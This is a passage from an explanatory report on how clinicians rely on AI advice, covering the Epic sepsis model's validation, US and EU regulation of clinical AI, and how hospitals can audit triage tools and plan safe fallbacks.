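The detailed results only partly support this. The reasoning group also got better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it, so the reasoning didn't help them reject errors any better than a single diagnosis did. They did worse only with the list, repeating a wrong first item 63% to 80% of the time. Even that difference is uncertain, because the model was wrong about different cases in each format.

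The quality of the reasoning also made little difference. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it in 90.8% of cases if the reasoning was sound and in 94.0% if it was faulty. This suggests they weren't relying heavily on the reasoning, though they may have recognized the correct diagnosis themselves.

Spitzer and colleagues found a benefit from the reasoning after adjusting for the quality of the advice. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. As they note, this check removes the cases where AI support mattered most. Step-by-step reasoning may well help radiologists, but this trial doesn't establish that it helps them catch mistakes.

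### Labels and citations

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October news report, describes a randomized study of internal medicine faculty. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as human specialists' advice, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. This suggests that the label "AI" no longer deters many doctors. It doesn't show that their reliance was well placed, because the rates would be similar whether doctors judged every recommendation on its merits or accepted everything.

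Doctors' stated opinions of a source can also differ from how they act on its advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* cites earlier findings that people rated AI advice as lower in quality than human advice but followed both equally often. A survey of trust could therefore miss how labeling advice as AI or human affects decisions, or find an effect where decisions don't change.

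Companies that sell curated tools rely on more specific labels, such as "medical", "expert-curated" and "source cited". No published trial seems to have given clinicians identical answers under these labels and measured how often they follow them. The closest evidence comes from studies of the public. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that people were more likely to favour an AI option when told that its training data were representative and high-quality. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, about 1,500 people judged advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The attributed source had a clear but small effect. It explained about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it.

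*Physician Response Evaluation with Contextual Insights vs Standard Engines* is a registered trial that plans to assign 56 internal medicine doctors to OpenEvidence or ChatGPT and score their work on real cases. The results should help a hospital choose between the two products, but they can't show whether a medical brand itself changes doctors' trust, because the products' answers will differ as well as their names. Testing that would require showing all the doctors the same ChatGPT answer, labeled with a medical brand for half of them and as ChatGPT for the other half.

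References might also raise trust simply by being there, as may have happened when physicians in Feng and colleagues' comparison could see OpenEvidence's citations. There seems to be no published figure for how often clinicians open the sources. For the general public, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of less than 1% for people who see Google's AI Overviews and click through to check the summary. Doctors with a patient to treat have more reason to check. The companies could presumably work out how often clinicians do so from usage logs, and a hospital could ask for that figure before buying a tool because of its references.

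### Persuasion and its remedies

Lack and colleagues think that explanations from language models mainly persuade. They argue that text resembling human reasoning leads people to see the model as able to reason. People who also believe the model knows more than they do may defer to it over their own judgment. Lack and colleagues point out that someone whose washing machine keeps underestimating its cycle time soon learns to ignore the estimate, whereas a chatbot's user often never finds out whether an answer was right. They accept that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more accurate, but want to discourage people from asking models for reasons.

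Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but the lay people in the skin study behaved much as it predicts. The evidence on doctors is less clear. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Both useful explanations and merely persuasive ones would have this effect.

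Doctors also reject good advice, and in those cases some persuasion would help. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access gained only a small part of its advantage. As models improve, following them more often will help in more cases, but doctors will also get less practice at spotting errors.

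Better design and training might make doctors more selective about when they rely on a model. Xu, Hu and colleagues want doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. When the two disagree, they suggest showing more evidence, such as similar images or findings that don't fit. This seems a sensible use of a doctor's time, although they found no gain in final accuracy when doctors went first. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses, but did little afterwards. Early advice may simply have more influence, whether it is right or wrong.

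*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they get AI-literacy training. Qazi and colleagues' results don't contradict this, since untrained physicians might have done even worse than the trained ones in their study.

Another common proposal is to show the model's uncertainty. Orson Xu, the skin study's lead author, told Columbia that a good health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. But lay people in his study who saw only a prediction and a confidence figure lost 14.6 points when the model was wrong. A confidence figure can help only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. A deliberately biased model, or one moved to a hospital with different patients, may give wrong answers with high confidence figures. For the breathless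 woman, a warning that the model had no oxygen reading would probably be more useful than "82% confident", because the nurse could then measure her oxygen.

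## Audits in hospital use and in emergency care

Researchers running a trial know which advice is wrong, but a hospital usually finds out later, if at all. It therefore has to test a model on its own patients before clinicians rely on it and keep testing afterwards. Hundreds of US hospitals installed a sepsis alarm from Epic, a leading supplier of patient-record software, before outsiders had published much evidence on how well it worked.

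### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic's model calculates a sepsis risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes. The first version was a form of logistic regression trained on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It predicted only sepsis and was far smaller and simpler than any language model. Epic did not publish the formula, although it said administrators at customer hospitals could see it.

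*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed 67% of all stays with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

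Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Some of the model's apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and an alarm based on those signs is of little use to them. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the study also excluded predictions made after staff had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture or antibiotics.

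The results in emergency departments are mixed. Ostermayer and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county departments and found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial with 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, in which the alarm appeared in the record and notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alarm and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the alarm group spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial can't separate the model's contribution from the pharmacist's, but it suggests that a weak predictor can help if it prompts someone to see the patient.

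Epic overhauled the model in 2022, STAT reported at the time. It changed the inputs and the definition of sepsis, and began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. The Michigan figures therefore don't apply to the new version. A good result for the new version at one hospital would be weak evidence of how well it works at another, because each would have its own trained copy.

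The model was small and specialized, and customers could apparently read its formula. Researchers revealed its weakness by comparing its scores with patient outcomes.

### What suppliers have to disclose

A hospital's first evidence about a product usually comes from the supplier's own documents. Since January 2025, federally certified US health record software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it offers. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed in validation and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

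Both requirements end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, dropped them in a rule known as HTI-5. Developers will no longer have to display the attributes or update them, and federal certifiers will stop checking how developers monitor for declining performance (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

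ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these labels and that compliance costs discouraged investment. In a passage that Healthcare Dive quotes, it also wrote that it had no public evidence of the labels leading anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. It's fair to expect such evidence for any disclosure rule, but ONC proposed the repeal less than a year after the requirement took effect, which left little time for it to appear. The California Department of Justice (2026) urged ONC to keep the labels, calling their removal a step backwards for accountability.

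Some of the public comments made the more convincing objection that the main readers were always a hospital's purchasing and safety committees, not bedside clinicians. In the Epic case, a committee could have learned from a label how the developer had defined sepsis and whether anyone independent had tested the model. The label would also have repeated the 0.76 to 0.83, so the committee would still have needed a local test.

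A hospital can now write the same 31 items into its contract. Imanov and colleagues suggest several more that matter once a tool is in use: which measures the developer will monitor, what would trigger an update, how to return to the previous version, and when support will end. A large health system can probably insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and gained the most from a rule that applied to everyone.

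According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the rule covered only tools that came with certified health record software. It applied to sepsis alarms and readmission scores, and to a language model if the software's supplier offered it as a predictive tool. It did not apply to a chatbot that a doctor used through a separate account.

### When the FDA treats software as a device

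The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. A law passed in 2016 exempts some decision-support software, and the agency's current interpretation dates from January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
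2. It works from medical information such as notes, single test results or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't direct the decision.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition for exemption from device regulation comes close to requiring that AI be auditable, and the FDA thinks urgent software fails it. The agency reasons that clinicians making critical, time-sensitive decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly. It therefore counts sepsis and stroke alarms as devices, along with software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. Software that estimates long-term cardiovascular risk can be exempt, but the same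 software becomes a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The breathless woman's case therefore depends on what the software is for. If it takes her symptoms, vital signs and blood results and lists possible diagnoses for a doctor to consider, it may be exempt. If it tells the nurse that she needs treatment immediately, it's probably a device. The same seems true even of a program that only adds up her NEWS2 score and pages the doctor, though anyone could check the sum. The boundary is also vague because the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out.

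For less urgent uses, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's method, data and validation results, however complex the software is. It doesn't ask for a model that people can read. One of its examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Although the decision isn't urgent, the tool counts as a device because its maker doesn't adequately explain which inputs it uses, whether the test data were independent, or what drove each recommendation.

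A company that builds on another developer's general model may struggle to describe the data used to train it. A hospital that fine-tunes a small open-weight model may have the same problem if the pre-training data are secret. The guidance has no separate rules for language models, and it isn't clear how much of the pre-training data the description would have to cover. Disclosure can keep non-urgent tools out of device regulation, though not urgent ones, so suppliers of non-urgent tools still have a reason to publish much of what HTI-5 no longer requires.

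In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It would sort them by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A triage tool whose advice a nurse must confirm would rank lower on independence than one that orders a scan by itself, but both could cause serious harm. The FDA is also considering whether to require some devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). The agency has received more than 500 comments but hasn't issued a rule.

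### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their purpose, so a small specialist model and a large general one face the same duties if they do the same medical job. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that device needs approval from an outside body. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed an amendment that would have moved medical devices to a different part of the Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the final agreement kept them under both the high-risk rules and the existing device rules.

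The same agreement delayed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027.

The Act's list of stand-alone systems includes emergency patient triage. MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act Omnibus Amendment 2026 Medical Device Impact Guide* puts triage algorithms in this category if they are not certified as medical devices. A triage tool that is also a medical device could fit both categories, so its supplier would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

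The Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check data quality, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it, and that person must know about automation bias and be able to stop the system. Hospitals must monitor the system in use and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties also apply to urgent tools, but the Act gives no guidance on how a nurse with two minutes per patient should oversee one.

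Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. That gives a supplier some reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements.

Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content and give technical information to companies that build on their models. This disclosure helps companies that make clinical products, but it does not involve testing the model on patients. A hospital can take on the legal duties of a supplier if it turns a general model into a triage tool itself or trains its own small model for that purpose.

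### From silent trial to withdrawal

Suppose an emergency department with 60,000 arrivals a year buys a tool that marks patients as urgent or able to wait. The documents look good, so the department next runs a silent trial, in which the tool processes every arrival but the staff treating patients don't see the results.

A silent trial tests the hospital's data feed as well as the model. Oxygen readings may reach the software 20 minutes after the nurse takes them, or the software may read the hospital's code for "not measured" as a zero. Either problem could cause a model that did well on complete records to fail, and the trial lets staff find out before any patient is affected. Staff can also count the alarms per shift and compare the tool's decisions with what they later learn about each patient.

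Three months would give the hospital 15,000 arrivals. If a particular emergency affects one arrival in 1,000, only about 15 of them would have it, and a model that caught all 15 could still have a true miss rate of up to 18%. The hospital can add older cases from its records, provided it removes anything staff wrote after triage. The emergency-department benchmark, which used discharge notes, shows how easily later information gets into the test cases.

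The table compares what a hospital can do at each stage.

| Stage | Small model on the hospital's machines | General model that a supplier hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Examine the parameters; ask the developer for training data | Rely on documents and test answers; fix the version and notice period by contract |
| Silent trial | Test live and past patients without sending notes outside | Test the same patients if privacy terms allow |
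| Launch | Control the model, threshold and display, but supply the engineers | Control the instructions and display; the supplier runs the model |
| Monitoring | Log everything and rerun any case exactly | Log inputs and answers; rerun cases while the version remains available |
| Update | Choose when to update, and retest first | Retest before the supplier's deadline |
| Withdrawal | Restore an old version from saved files | Switch to another version or supplier, if one is ready |

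At launch, the hospital could switch the tool on for randomly chosen shifts. Comparing shifts with and without the tool would show whether patients benefit, which a silent trial can't do because nobody acts on the advice. The Cleveland trial used a similar method but randomized individual patients.

When the model is updated, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same incoming patients. If the versions disagree on 100 of a month's 5,000 patients, doctors can review those 100 and learn most of what the update changed. They won't see the emergencies that both versions miss, so they also need a set of past cases with known outcomes.

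A hospital that controls its own model can keep the same version forever, but it may do so because nobody has time to test a new one, even as guidelines and patients change. A hosted model's supplier may retire the old version on a fixed date, which at least makes the hospital consider whether to adopt a new one.

Audit logs should also record staff decisions. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for certain treatments is an example from insurance rather than diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases the AI hadn't approved. Outsiders learned this only because the programme had recorded both decisions and the records were released through a lawsuit. A hospital that logs only the final triage category can't tell how often its nurses corrected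 the tool or how often those corrections were right.

A hospital should decide before launch what would make it switch the tool off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because the arrival of Covid patients had caused too many false alarms. A separate study of 24 US hospitals found that daily alarms rose by 43% early in the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nobody had changed the model. Most hospitals would notice a surge in alarms, but they would find it much harder to notice that a model had stopped recognizing an emergency.

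### How long a fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed

Suppose the department's tool normally marks 90% of patients with a dangerous blood clot in the lung as urgent, but the figure drops to 75% after the hospital changes its note template. How long would it take to notice the drop?

Say that one arrival in 1,000 has such a clot, which makes five cases a month. The chance of exactly k misses in n cases is:

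P(k misses) = [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × mᵏ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here m, the chance of missing each case, is 0.10 before the change and 0.25 after it. The hospital needs a rule that rarely raises a false alarm but usually detects the fall in sensitivity. With 40 cases, it could investigate if the tool misses eight or more. Summing the formula for k from 8 to 40 gives a 4% chance of that happening if sensitivity is still 90%, and an 82% chance if it has fallen to 75%.

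Forty cases take eight months to arrive. By then the tool will have missed about ten patients with clots, six more than if it had kept working normally. There is still an 18% chance that the hospital will not have noticed the drop in performance.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the count starts on the day the template changes and that the hospital learns about every miss. A patient sent home with a clot may go to another hospital, or die without a diagnosis. And if staff check the running total every month, each check adds a chance of a false alarm, so they need a stricter rule than eight misses.

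An audit can detect a larger fall in sensitivity sooner. If sensitivity fell to 50%, a rule that flags four or more misses in ten cases would detect the fall 83% of the time, within two months. A smaller hospital that sees one clot a month would need more than three years to collect the 40 cases needed to detect the original fall.

Ten hospitals of the first size could together collect 40 cases in less than a month, but only if they all use the same model and the same fault affects them all. This favors a shared product, either a large hosted model or a small one that every hospital runs unchanged. If each hospital fine-tunes its own copy, the copies may fail in different ways, and pooled results could hide a failure at one site. Local training improved predictions from hospital records, but it also leaves each hospital with fewer cases for evaluating its own version.

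Frequent updates make a fall in sensitivity harder to detect. If a supplier replaces its model every three months, this hospital would see about 15 clots while each version is in use. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the hospital would have to wait for five misses before raising an alarm. It would then have only a 31% chance of detecting the fall in sensitivity to 75% before the next version arrived.

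A change in the share of arrivals the tool marks as urgent is a faster warning sign. If that share is usually 15% and falls to 12%, a week of arrivals is usually enough to notice. The fall wouldn't show whether the tool had begun to miss emergencies, but it would be a good reason to look. The hospital could also keep 200 old clot cases and run them through the tool after every change to the model or the template, with the notes converted to the new format. If the share of clots caught fell from 90% to 75%, the expected misses would rise from 20 to 50, and staff would know the same day. This test can detect the effects of software changes but not a change in the patients, since the stored cases stay the same.

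### What fails under time pressure

Most of the checks that work in a quiet clinic are impractical in an emergency. If a nurse spent two extra minutes on each arrival reading a reasoning trace or opening one source, this would take about five and a half hours a day in this department, and other patients would have to wait. Checking a short list of the inputs the tool used is more realistic, because the nurse has just taken those readings and can quickly spot a wrong one. All other checks have to happen before the patient arrives or after treatment.

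Reviewing cases afterwards can make a useful alarm look worse than it is, because the treatment it prompts changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would get much worse without quick treatment, and misses another ten who would too. It has caught 40 of 50, or 80%. If quick treatment prevents half of the 40 from getting worse, the records show 20 flagged patients and ten unflagged ones who got worse, so the tool seems to have caught only 20 of 30, or 67%. The share of alarms that look correct also falls, from 40% to 20%. A hospital could withdraw a good tool because of these figures. If it retrains the model on these records, the model may learn that patients like those it flagged are fairly safe, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia data.

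Treatment can prevent the outcome an alarm predicted, which makes a correct alarm look false. Counting diagnoses instead of deaths or collapses partly avoids this problem, since a scan that found a clot stays on record after the clot is treated. For conditions like sepsis, where prompt antibiotics can prevent the worst signs, the hospital may need a randomized comparison of care with and without the alarm. The best time to run one is at launch, because it is harder to justify once staff believe the alarm saves lives.

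Alarms help only if staff pay attention to them, and repeated alarms wear down that attention. In the Michigan study, doctors who responded only to a patient's first alarm would have had to assess eight patients for each one who turned out to have sepsis. If they had reassessed a patient every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to assess 109. Auditors should therefore count all the alarms staff receive per shift, including repeats. The sensitivity that matters is the share of emergencies in which someone acted on the alarm, which can fall even if the model's own sensitivity stays the same.

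Finally, the service may stop. A supplier that promises 99.9% availability can be down for almost nine hours a year without breaking that promise, and about 60 patients would arrive at this department in that time. A local model doesn't need an internet connection, but it still needs a working server, a data feed and someone who can repair both at any hour. A frozen feed is more dangerous than a complete outage because it's harder to notice. The screen could keep showing the breathless woman's score from an hour ago, when her oxygen was better.

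### A stated safe fallback

Engineers who build railway signals or aircraft controls assume that parts will fail. They list the ways a failure could hurt someone, state the conditions under which the system is safe to use, and specify what should happen outside those conditions. For example, a signal that loses power should stop the train. England's health service has applied a similar approach to software for years. Its standards require suppliers (DCB0129) and the organizations that install their products (DCB0160) to keep a log of hazards and argue in writing that the product is safe enough.

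Medicine rarely has a safe default like stopping a train. If a triage tool shuts down, patients keep arriving, and staff could misread a blank screen as meaning that nobody is in danger. Treating every patient without a score as urgent would leave the sickest in the same queue as everyone else. When a reading is missing or out of date, or the model hasn't answered within a few seconds, the software should display "no score" and the nurse should use a NEWS2 chart instead.

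A hospital could also use the chart alongside the model at all times, allowing the model to raise a patient's priority but never to lower it below the level the chart recommends. The breathless woman's score of 5 would then get her an urgent assessment even if the model misclassified her condition as a panic attack. Ordinary code can enforce this rule, and an auditor can read and exhaustively test that code regardless of the model's size.

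This arrangement limits one kind of harm without removing it. A patient with a torn aorta may have normal vital signs at first, so if the model misses her, the chart won't catch the problem either. A model that raises too many patients' priority can still delay care for others, and a nurse may look less closely at a patient it hasn't flagged. The hospital also gives up some of the benefit it may have wanted, because the model can't move patients with high chart scores down the queue.

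Both kinds of model can meet many of the other engineering requirements. A hospital can give either one a narrow task, a fixed list of outputs, a time limit and an off switch. A local model is easier to keep unchanged, and it can keep working when the internet fails. A good hosting company can offer spare machines and engineers on call, which few hospitals could match, but one fault at that company could affect every customer at once.

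Engineers can often calculate how likely a simple circuit is to fail from the known failure rates of its components. Nobody can do this with the parameters of a language model, small or large, so evidence of its reliability has to come from cases. To show that a tool fails on fewer than one arrival in a million, this department would need 50 years without a failure.

Nurses need to be able to sort patients using the triage chart when the AI tool is unavailable, but those who trained after the tool arrived may never have done so. A hospital can test this fallback by switching the tool off for an occasional shift, with extra staff present, and timing how long nurses take to sort the same mix of patients using the chart.
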